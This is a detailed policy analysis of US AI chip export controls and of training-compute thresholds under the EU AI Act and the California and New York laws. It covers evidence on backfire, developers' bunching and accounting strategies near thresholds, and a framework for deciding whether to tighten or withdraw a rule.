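Economists have studied earlier rounds of export controls with better comparison groups than anyone has for AI chips. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. It compares them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

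In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's share price fell 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across 156 suppliers. In the three years after a listing, suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower and employment 6.6% lower than they would otherwise have been. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. They also became 50% to 75% more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, much as banks over-comply with sanctions.

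The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, not an annual cost, and most of the listings came before the 2022 chip rules. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the study's researchers, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. The study itself offers limited support for the worry that lost sales will leave American companies with too little to invest. Their capital spending did not clearly fall, although capital spending is not the same as research spending.

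Crosignani and colleagues also found that the Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already sold to these Chinese companies earned more.

Foreign equipment makers gained too. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products covered by US controls with products and destinations that were not. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, but exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66% on average, including 139% for the EU and 65% for Japan.

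This displacement is especially awkward for officials who want to hold back Chinese chipmaking. It is less clear how much of the equipment could make advanced chips, because trade categories mix old and new types. Chinese companies may also have bought early because Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. A lasting increase in China's capacity would be much more worrying than temporary stockpiling.

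The best evidence on how export controls affect Chinese innovation comes from a 2007 BIS rule meant to keep American goods from China's military. BIS had planned to restrict 77 product categories but removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported restricted products with those that had imported only products from the 18 removed categories. The affected companies' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 90%, and they replaced only part of the lost supply with imports from other countries. Their research and development spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%.

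Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded even more strongly, increasing related patent applications by 361%. The percentage is so large because they started from almost nothing. The average rose by 0.07 applications per company a year, from about one for every 50 companies to one for every 11.

When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in patents remained significant. They identified suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, seven years after the rule, so their sample may favour companies that had succeeded in replacing American goods. The affected importers' sales also fell by about 3%, so they did not escape the damage even though their patents increased.

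Some studies find that patenting by Chinese companies on BIS's lists rose, while others find that it fell. Even a clear rise would not show that China could make a competitive AI chip, because making one depends on a few machines and materials that are unusually hard to copy.

American companies may also lose influence in ways that don't show up in sales figures. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields relative to other fields. Companies usually patent where they expect to do business, so the fall suggests that many expected to do less business in China.

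### Retaliation

China can also respond with export controls of its own. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that electronics companies need. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries, China announced license requirements for foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, metals important for magnets and electronics. The two governments soon agreed to suspend the subsidiary rule and the license requirements for a year.

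The timing suggests retaliation, but the United States and China were also fighting over tariffs, so not all of the harm can be attributed to chip controls. Rare earth shortages at American manufacturers are a side effect, but suspending a control to restore the supply undermines the policy itself, because Chinese subsidiaries can again buy what the rule had denied them.

To watch for retaliation, officials could track how long China takes to approve licences, how much stock manufacturers hold and which American controls come up in trade negotiations. Retaliation can also backfire. China's cuts to rare-earth exports in 2010 encouraged other countries to find new supplies and ways to use less, according to research cited by Liu and colleagues.

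### Did the controls build a rival?

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that export controls have strengthened China's push to make its own chips. China's government has spent an estimated $150 billion on the chip programme it began in 2014. It wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached only about 30%, partly because Chinese customers preferred better foreign products.

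The controls gave those customers a reason to buy Chinese equipment, because they could no longer count on foreign supplies. Chinese makers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Each sale gives them money and experience to develop the next machine. CNAS (2023) gave a similar warning to Khan and Flynn's soon after the first chip rules.

McGuire thinks Huawei's shortfall shows the controls are working. SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs to print denser chips, and Huawei cannot legally buy enough memory, so neither can compensate for weaker chips by making more of them. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's computing output. On this view, selling China more powerful American chips would solve the biggest problem facing Huawei's customers.

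Both accounts could be right, since controls can enlarge China's chip industry and still leave the country with less computing power. But neither account establishes what would have happened without controls. Huawei might have trailed Nvidia by just as much, so its shortfall doesn't prove that the controls work. Chinese equipment makers might also have gained market share anyway, after a decade of subsidies.

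Many of the people making these arguments have something to gain. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that the controls force the company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei, and Nvidia would profit if the government relaxed them. American AI developers benefit when their Chinese competitors have fewer chips, and Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter controls. Epoch thanks Saif Khan, who helped design the controls, among others, for comments on its Huawei analysis. Huawei has every reason to make its plans for future chips look impressive, so its 2025 disclosure that the Ascend 950 would be less powerful than the chip it replaced is more credible than most of the plan.

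The best evidence will be how much computing power Huawei produces with Chinese memory in 2027 and 2028, once the stockpile of foreign memory has run out. Epoch's central projection is about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If output falls in 2027 and then recovers to around that level, McGuire will have been right about the limits on Huawei. If Huawei makes 5 million without smuggled parts, China will have a serious domestic rival to Nvidia, and estimates of how much the controls have hurt China will look very different.

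That would not show whether the controls had created the rival. Researchers could investigate this by comparing types of chipmaking equipment, much as Liu and colleagues compared restricted products with those that BIS left out. If Chinese machines gain market share fastest where the United States restricts foreign ones, the controls are probably responsible for some of the growth. If they gain equally across all types, subsidies are a better explanation, although fear of future controls could also lead buyers to choose Chinese machines where foreign ones are still unrestricted.

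There is already a little evidence of this kind. US rules do not cover most machines for bonding chips together in layers, and Chinese companies have been buying more of them from abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Chinese equipment makers reached 40% of their home market in etching and thin-film deposition, where US rules restrict many foreign machines. The contrast suggests that Chinese chipmakers still choose foreign equipment when they can get it, and that the controls are causing some of the substitution. However, the Chinese company Naura introduced a bonding machine in March 2026.

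## Watching how developers respond to compute thresholds

Officials who regulate computers by a numerical threshold have to keep changing it. The US limit on computer exports was 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1991. In January 2001 President Clinton announced an increase to 85,000, which meant the limit had doubled roughly once a year. The government raised it again, to 190,000, in 2002. The measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006 counts only floating-point operations and gives extra weight to the specialised processors in high-end machines. The government has had to raise the limit under this measure several times too.

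The MTOPS limit came to cover ordinary computers that worried nobody, and it missed powerful clusters built from machines that were each below the limit. Compute thresholds for AI models could fail in both ways. Officials need to follow the technology to notice the first kind of failure, and what developers do to notice the second.

### Why researchers chose training compute

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone uses them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, sets out the case for using training compute. Developers can't train a model without it, they can estimate it before they start, and outsiders can check it afterwards. The largest training runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold also spares universities and small companies.

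Scaling laws connect compute with risk. They describe how a model's prediction errors fall steadily as compute increases. Its abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but scores jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The jumps may matter even if these researchers are right, because a nearly correct answer is often useless in practice. If abilities can appear without warning, regulators have a reason to examine every very large model rather than wait for evidence that one is dangerous.

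The calculation itself is easy. Here it is for two models that learn from the same 15 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 405 billion:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first is 37% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and the second is more than three times the threshold. Nobody has to test either model to know this. But the result doesn't depend on what was in the training data or on anything the developer does after training.

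### The thresholds in late 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, at 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The main thresholds are now in the EU and two American states.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Status in December 2026 | Fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
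| Heaviest duties apply to | Every developer above the threshold | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Who can change the threshold | European Commission | State legislature | State legislature |

The EU's duties for developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act delayed many rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for the largest models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

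New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to "large developers" that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the heaviest duties.

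### Measuring bunching

If some developers hold back to stay below a threshold, there should be too many models just under it and too few just over it. Economists measure this kind of bunching at tax thresholds, and the same method works for models:

1. Sort models into ranges of training compute, each wider than the last by the same factor.
2. Ignore the ranges near the threshold and draw a smooth curve through the others.
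3. Use the curve to estimate how many models the ranges near the threshold would normally contain.
4. Compare these estimates with the actual numbers.

In this invented example, each range would normally contain about 20% fewer models than the one before.

| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Expected models | Actual models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 to 6.3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
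| 6.3 to 10 | 13 | 22 | +9 |
| **EU threshold** | | | |
| 10 to 16 | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| 16 to 25 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| 25 to 40 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Nine extra models appear below the threshold and nine are missing above it, which suggests that nine developers trained smaller models than they otherwise would have. If the nine extra models had appeared without any missing above, a better explanation would be new companies that never planned to exceed the threshold. If models were missing above with no extra ones below, developers might be keeping their largest models out of the EU.

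Bunching is hard to detect when there are few models. If 13 models are expected, 22 or more would occur by chance only about once in 70 tries. If 3 are expected, 5 or more would occur by chance almost once in five tries, even though the ratio of observed to expected models is similar. Epoch AI has identified only 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many of the compute figures are also estimates. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch infers training compute partly from how well the model scores on benchmarks. Twofold errors would scatter a real cluster across several rows of the table. The method also assumes the usual relationship between compute and scores, which would not hold for a developer who had found a way to get more ability from less training.

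The Commission could get better data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers above 10²⁵ to report their compute to two significant figures. The figure may be off by up to 30%, so a model with a reported 9 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.2 × 10²⁵. Developers of smaller general-purpose models, usually those above 10²³, don't have to notify anyone, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they must record their compute and show the records to its AI Office on request. If officials asked only about models above the threshold, they would have half of the table. Developers of open models are exempt from keeping these records, but they often publish parameters and token counts, so anyone can calculate their compute.

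To check whether the AI Act causes models to cluster just below 10²⁵, researchers can look at models that developers don't offer in Europe. If these cluster there too, something other than the Act is responsible. This works better than comparing models from before and after the law, because only a handful had reached 10²⁵ when EU negotiators settled on the number in December 2023.

Bunching is still a prediction. Leading developers have little reason to bunch because their models are far above the threshold, so it is more likely among companies slightly behind them. Fines have been possible for only four months, less time than many developers need to plan, train and release a model.

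Even clear bunching would not show that a threshold had backfired. In the table, 25 models should have been above the threshold, but only 16 were. Suppose that every developer above it tests its model for dangerous abilities and that the nine who moved below it do not. The law has then raised the number of tested models to 16 if developers would have tested 12 of the 25 voluntarily, but lowered it if they would have tested 20. The second case could be backfire. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to record voluntary testing as well as compute.

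### Spending more on running models

A developer can also train a smaller model and compensate by using more computing when the model produces answers, a stage called inference. "Reasoning" models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, use much more computing at this stage because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) warned that scaling up inference could undermine compute thresholds. It cites an estimate that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as three to ten times as much training, although the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. On that estimate, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if given ten times as much inference.

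Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for this pattern in benchmark results. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with ten times as much compute achieved with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. But the token counts differ by a factor of only 14, and smaller models use less compute per token. If the smaller model had a third as many parameters, as it would if its developer had cut parameters and data equally, it would need about five times as much inference compute. The increase in inference compute may therefore be considerably smaller than the study's main figure suggests.

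Whether it makes sense depends on how many answers people want. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP uses 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. A developer that cuts training compute by a factor of ten saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each answer then needs 25 times as much computing, the saving runs out after:

9 × 10²⁴ / (24 × 3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million answers

If each answer needs only five times as much compute, the extra use cancels out the saving from training after 750 million answers. The most popular chatbots give more answers than that in a day, so their developers would soon use far more compute than they saved by training less to avoid a threshold. Someone who needs good answers to a few hard questions would use far less compute overall. Ord makes a similar point about misuse. A person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons doesn't need to serve millions of users, so with more inference,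 more models could provide the ability that person needs.

Inference has not made training compute irrelevant, though. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers might soon gain little from larger training runs, which would leave laws based on training compute out of date. Ruiloba Portilla's data, from a year and a half later, show that models with more training compute still score higher at every level of inference. The gains from inference also level off in every period the study covers, and they vary by task. OpenAI has released two open models that differ about ninefold in training compute. The larger one gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

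These models differ in many ways besides compute, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of the trade. The comparisons also don't show that anyone made the trade to avoid a law. Developers moved towards inference because it gave better results, before any EU duty applied. A shift concentrated among developers just below a threshold, with no similar change among those far above or far below it, would be more suspicious.

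### Learning from larger models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The new model can pick up abilities that took far more compute to create in the original.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its published training figures, 37 billion parameters in use at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek put the direct cost at less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues argue that the true cost was much higher, because that figure left out the training of R1, a stronger reasoning model whose outputs had helped to improve V3. They had no figures for R1, so the example shows how a count can mislead but not how large the error was.

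When developers count the compute for a distilled model, the Commission lets them leave out the compute that went into its teacher model. Casper and colleagues would include it, because otherwise developers have a reason to move as much compute as possible into whatever the rules exempt. The Commission's approach has some merit. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP and distils 20 small ones from it. If the teacher's compute counted each time, all 20 would be far above the EU threshold, including any that could do little more than summarise emails.

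New York tried a compromise. Its original law covered a distilled model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California's law doesn't mention distillation.

A small model that scores much better than expected for its compute may have been distilled. Better algorithms and better data have the same effect, so officials would also need to know where the training data came from. They could then check whether distilled models were becoming more common just below a threshold than elsewhere.

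### What counts as training

Even when developers and regulators agree on a threshold, they can disagree about whether a model exceeds it. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on the main phase of training, so counting only the main phase would have missed about half of the compute.

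The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions. The table compares its approach with that of Casper and colleagues.

| Compute used for | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data, including discarded data | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Count |
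| Experiments that fail | Leave out | Count in most cases |
| Testing for risks to society | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training that only makes the model safer | Count | Leave out |

The first row can matter more than it seems. At about two operations per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model uses 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to spare before it reaches the EU threshold. Its developer would use all of that by generating:

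3.7 × 10²⁴ / (8.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.6 trillion tokens

If the developer discards nine of every ten tokens it generates, it keeps 460 billion, only 3% of the model's 15 trillion training tokens. Yet generating all of them, including the discarded ones, would add enough compute to bring the model under the EU's strictest rules. A developer who counted only the data it kept would report less than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and conclude that it had no duty to notify.

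Under US chip rules, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) depends on the bit length of each operation, but every operation counts equally toward the EU threshold. Developers can train faster by using numbers with fewer bits, but this doesn't reduce the number of operations counted.

Both sides in the accounting debate have a stake in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends leaving out the compute used on abandoned versions of a model, which would lower its members' totals. Casper and colleagues call this a loophole. One of them, Schreier, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funds the other two.

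These disputes are useful evidence. If developers just below a threshold claim more exemptions than those far above it, they are probably choosing how to count compute so that they stay below it. Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that give a reason for each exemption and that auditors can check. Without such reports, officials would see only the total compute.

### Safety work that adds to the count

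A compute threshold would backfire most directly by discouraging safety work. If training a model to refuse criminal requests counts toward a threshold that triggers legal duties, a developer near the threshold has a reason to do less of that training. Casper and colleagues propose not counting compute used for work that only reduces risks to society, such as this kind of training, removing child abuse material from data, and testing for national security risks.

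The Commission has dealt with part of the problem by leaving out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Safety training still counts, because it changes the model's parameters. But the amounts are usually small. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of safety examples would take:

6 × 70 billion × 10 billion = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than 0.1% of the compute the model has already used. Only a developer almost exactly at the threshold would gain by skipping it, although safety methods that rely on heavy reinforcement learning could use much more.

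A broad exemption for safety work could do more harm than the problem it solves, because much of that work also makes models more useful and developers can describe ordinary improvements as safety measures. Casper and colleagues would therefore require a written justification for each exemption. Researchers could check whether the problem is real by comparing how often models just below and just above the threshold comply with dangerous requests. A gap wouldn't prove that developers had cut safety training to save compute, because developers above the threshold have legal duties that should make their models safer anyway. Internal planning documents or interviews with engineers would be stronger evidence.

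### Too many models or too few

Two trends would make a fixed threshold less accurate even if no developer tried to avoid it. One is a reason to raise the threshold, and the other is a reason to lower it.

Developers keep training larger models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Developers also keep learning to do more with the same compute. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months.

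The table shows what would happen to a threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP if both trends continued for the three years after December 2023.

| Purpose of the threshold | December 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only models near the frontier | 10²⁵ | about 10²⁷ |
| Cover every model as capable as a 10²⁵ FLOP model was in 2023 | 10²⁵ | about 6 × 10²³ |

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Ord thought in 2025 that growth in the main phase of training had slowed, which would lower the first figure but still leave a very large gap. The 70-billion-parameter model, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is now far too small to be a frontier model. Yet its training used ten times the compute that a developer would need to match what worried legislators in 2023.

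Officials therefore have to decide what a threshold is for before they can judge whether it is too high or too low. The Commission has largely done so. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines say that this level should rise over time. Erben and colleagues likewise advise using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For that purpose, the EU's threshold is already too low. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The American threshold of 10²⁶ is higher, but Epoch AI expects more than 200 models to exceed it by 2030, up from a few in 2025.

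Raising the threshold is the wrong response for a legislator concerned about a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when other companies train bigger ones. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would eventually cover university laboratories and remove one of the main reasons for using compute as the measure.

Pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has often warned about the technology's dangers, and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission can make the change without a new law, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in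 April that it had not committed to one, even though tens of models would soon exceed the threshold. Both the technical and commercial arguments favor a higher threshold, so a decision to raise it would not show which one persuaded officials.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds say they are only a filter, whereas many of these objections treat them as a measure of danger. In the defenders' view, regulators should use compute to choose which models to look at first, then use evaluations to find out what those models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes this position, and accepts that compute doesn't track every risk and that the threshold needs regular updates.

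EU law follows this approach in part. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below 10²⁵ if it is equally capable. Promising safeguards doesn't exempt a developer, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties. The developer also remains bound by the duties while the Commission considers its argument, even if the threshold caught its model by mistake.

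These procedures give officials a simple way to check the threshold. If the Commission accepts many developers' arguments, the threshold covers models it was not meant to cover. If the Commission often adds models below the threshold, the threshold is missing some that matter. A low number of additions is harder to interpret, since developers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, and officials can't add a model they have never examined.

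Caputo doubts that the threshold will remain only a first step. The AI Office has limited staff, and a number is much easier to apply than a general test of capability, so the office may end up deciding most cases by the number alone. A filter also has to flag every model that deserves a closer look. Distilled models and heavy use of inference are therefore a more serious problem for the defenders' argument than a long list of harmless models above the threshold, which takes time and money to review but leaves fewer dangers unexamined.

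### Proposed repairs

Most proposals keep the threshold and change the rules around it. Casper and colleagues want officials to review thresholds and accounting rules as often as every three to six months. Such frequent reviews might keep up with the technology, but a company can take longer than that to plan and train a model, so it would not know at the start which rules would apply at the end. Erben and colleagues suggest regular reviews supported by expert groups.

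American states have less flexibility. California's Department of Technology assesses the law each year and can advise legislators to change which companies it covers, but can't change the threshold itself. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the number from 2027. It would also have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

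Casper and colleagues also suggest a separate cost threshold, so that a developer who exceeds either one has to comply. Machine-written data takes a lot of compute but little money, while data from human experts is expensive but takes no compute, so a developer trying to stay below one threshold would often move closer to the other. New York had a cost test and dropped it, which made its law simpler and more like California's but removed this protection.

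Caputo would rely less on any single number and have regulators monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms as well. The EU could also add benchmark scores to its test for high-impact capabilities. Scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they aren't available before training, and a developer could try to avoid the duties by making a model score badly.

How hard developers try to avoid a threshold will depend on the consequences of crossing it. In the EU and the American states, those who do must write reports, run tests and manage risks, which large companies can afford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². The 70-billion-parameter model would be illegal under that agreement. A 30%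 margin of error and self-reported totals may be good enough for deciding who files a report, but they would be much too loose for enforcing a ban, because developers would have far more to gain from hiding compute or shifting it elsewhere.

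## Deciding whether to tighten, amend or withdraw a rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both loosened and tightened its chip controls in 2026. In January it began to consider licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, which it had previously refused almost automatically. In November it restricted renting chips to Chinese companies and extended licence requirements to five more countries. These moves aren't necessarily inconsistent, since the same controls can be too strict in one place and too easy to avoid in another. But officials can do harm if they respond to one problem with the remedy for another.

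### Matching the response to the fault

| What the evidence shows | Response to try first | When it is the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage: restricted goods still reach banned buyers | More inspections and prosecutions | Enforcement would cost more than the remaining leakage |
| Displacement: the activity moves to a route the rule does not cover | Extend the rule to that route, or exempt lawful trade that the rule is driving away | The next route is more dangerous or harder to watch |
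| Over-compliance: suppliers refuse lawful customers | Clear guidance and quick licences | Banned buyers can easily pose as lawful ones |
| Substitution: domestic products replace restricted ones | Allow more sales, or restrict the machines that make the substitutes | The substitutes would have appeared anyway |
| Stale limit: the number covers too much or too little | Change the number | The measure itself no longer tracks the harm |
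| Net harm: the total is higher than without the rule | Suspend the rule | Suspension would not undo the harm |

In Congo, stopping more smuggled tin would probably have sent more miners to the gold mines, where most of the extra violence occurred. Smuggling was easy to see, which made stricter enforcement tempting, but an exemption for ore from mines without armed groups would have suited the problem better because buyers were avoiding those mines too.

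### How an extension can create the next gap

Suppose Chinese companies rent 40 units of computing power abroad and BIS blocks all of it. If 60% of that demand moves to smuggled chips, 24 units reappear and the block removes only 16. Closing the smuggling route removes about 10 more if 60% of the remaining demand again moves elsewhere, and a third round on the same terms removes about 6. If each round causes lawful customers a loss equivalent to 8 units, the third is not worth it.

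The first round might also do more harm than good. An official who considers a smuggled chip twice as harmful as a rented one would count the 24 smuggled units as equivalent to 48 rented ones, more than the 40 they replaced.

Tang and Tran expect buyers to switch between renting and buying. If renting becomes harder, Chinese companies may buy or smuggle more hardware, and if they can buy H200s, they may rent less. BIS has already dealt with several rounds of such switching. When it revised the chip rules in October 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) mentioned press reports that more updates would follow at least annually.

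The chip controls may already have another gap. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export legally, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the list price of about $12,000 each, the cards would cost more than $35 billion. BIS could lower its limits to cover them, but it would then restrict ordinary graphics cards, much as the old computer controls came to cover ordinary computers.

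Splitting up work causes a similar problem for limits on renting. Some experts in Tang and Tran's working group said that if a customer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, officials might need a threshold ten times lower to catch it. For the November rule, that would mean:

1,200,000 / 15,824 ≈ 76 H100s

A limit that low would affect many more small companies and research groups. Officials would also need cloud companies to share data on customers' identities, payments and usage patterns in order to link rentals from unconnected providers. Others in the group replied that a well-chosen threshold could stay high, because ordinary work uses far less computing than training a leading model.

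### When to withdraw a rule

Officials seldom know for certain that a rule has backfired, so they have to weigh two possible mistakes. Suppose that keeping a backfiring rule costs 10 and dropping a working one costs 6, in whatever units they use for harm. If the chance that the rule is backfiring is *p*, the expected costs are:

keep = 10*p*

withdraw = 6(1 − *p*)

Keeping the rule and withdrawing it are equally good choices when *p*, the probability that it is backfiring, is 6/16, or 37.5%. Above that, officials should withdraw it. At 40%, they should do so even though the rule is more likely to be working than backfiring, because keeping a rule that backfires does more harm than withdrawing one that works.

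That calculation assumes that withdrawal ends all of the harm. If it ends only half, then withdrawing a backfiring rule still leaves a cost of 5, and the comparison becomes:

10*p* = 5*p* + 6(1 − *p*)

The break-even chance rises to 6/11, or about 55%.

| Share of the future harm that withdrawal prevents | Withdraw if the chance of backfire is above |
|---|---|
| All | 37.5% |
| Half | 55% |
| One fifth | 75% |
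| None | Never |

Permanent effects can also be a reason to act sooner. If another year of controls would give Huawei customers that Nvidia could never win back, the harm from keeping a backfiring rule might be 20 instead of 10. As long as withdrawal could still prevent all of that harm, the break-even chance of backfire would be only 6/26, or 23%. But nobody can recall a chip after selling it. If that raised the harm from dropping a working rule from 6 to 15, and the harm from keeping a backfiring one were still 10, officials should wait until the chance of backfire is above 60%.

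People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about what to do, because how much weight they give each harm depends partly on their values. An official who worries mainly about China's military will see more harm in dropping a rule that works than an official who worries about Nvidia's market share.

Near the break-even point, learning whether the rule is backfiring matters more than the choice between keeping and withdrawing it. At a 40% chance of backfiring, keeping the rule has an expected loss of 4 and withdrawing it 3.6, a difference of only 0.4. Knowing for certain would avoid the remaining 3.6, so a study would be worth a good deal of money and some delay.

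### The H200 licences

Withdrawing a rule may restore little, as the H200 case shows. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the January policy requires an independent American laboratory to test each shipment and the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States already, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip just below the limit, as it did with the H20. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s.

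*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a commentary critical of the controls, reports that Chinese customs officers received instructions in January to block Nvidia's H200 chip, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned no revenue from H200 sales to China. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each.

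Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She gave no reason.

Reuters' sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sales, or the sources' number is too high.

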